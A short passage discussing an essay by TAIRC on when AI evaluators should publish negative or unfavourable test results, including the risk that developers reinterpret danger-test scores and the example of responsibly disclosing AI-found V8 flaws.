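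*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay from a group called TAIRC, proposes that evaluators should release an unfavourable result if the method was sound and the result would change a reasonable reader's belief or action. They should label inconclusive results as such, and delay details that would expose an unrepaired security flaw. If a correctable fault might explain a result, they should fix it and repeat the test before publishing.

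That last rule is risky in danger testing, because a developer may look for faults only after a high score. Publishing both the original result and the repeat would let readers see whether this had happened. This would resemble a Registered Report, in which the commitment to publish comes before the result.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold a test's details than its outcome. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had found two unknown flaws during its V8 test while it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. It could do so without explaining how to exploit the flaws.
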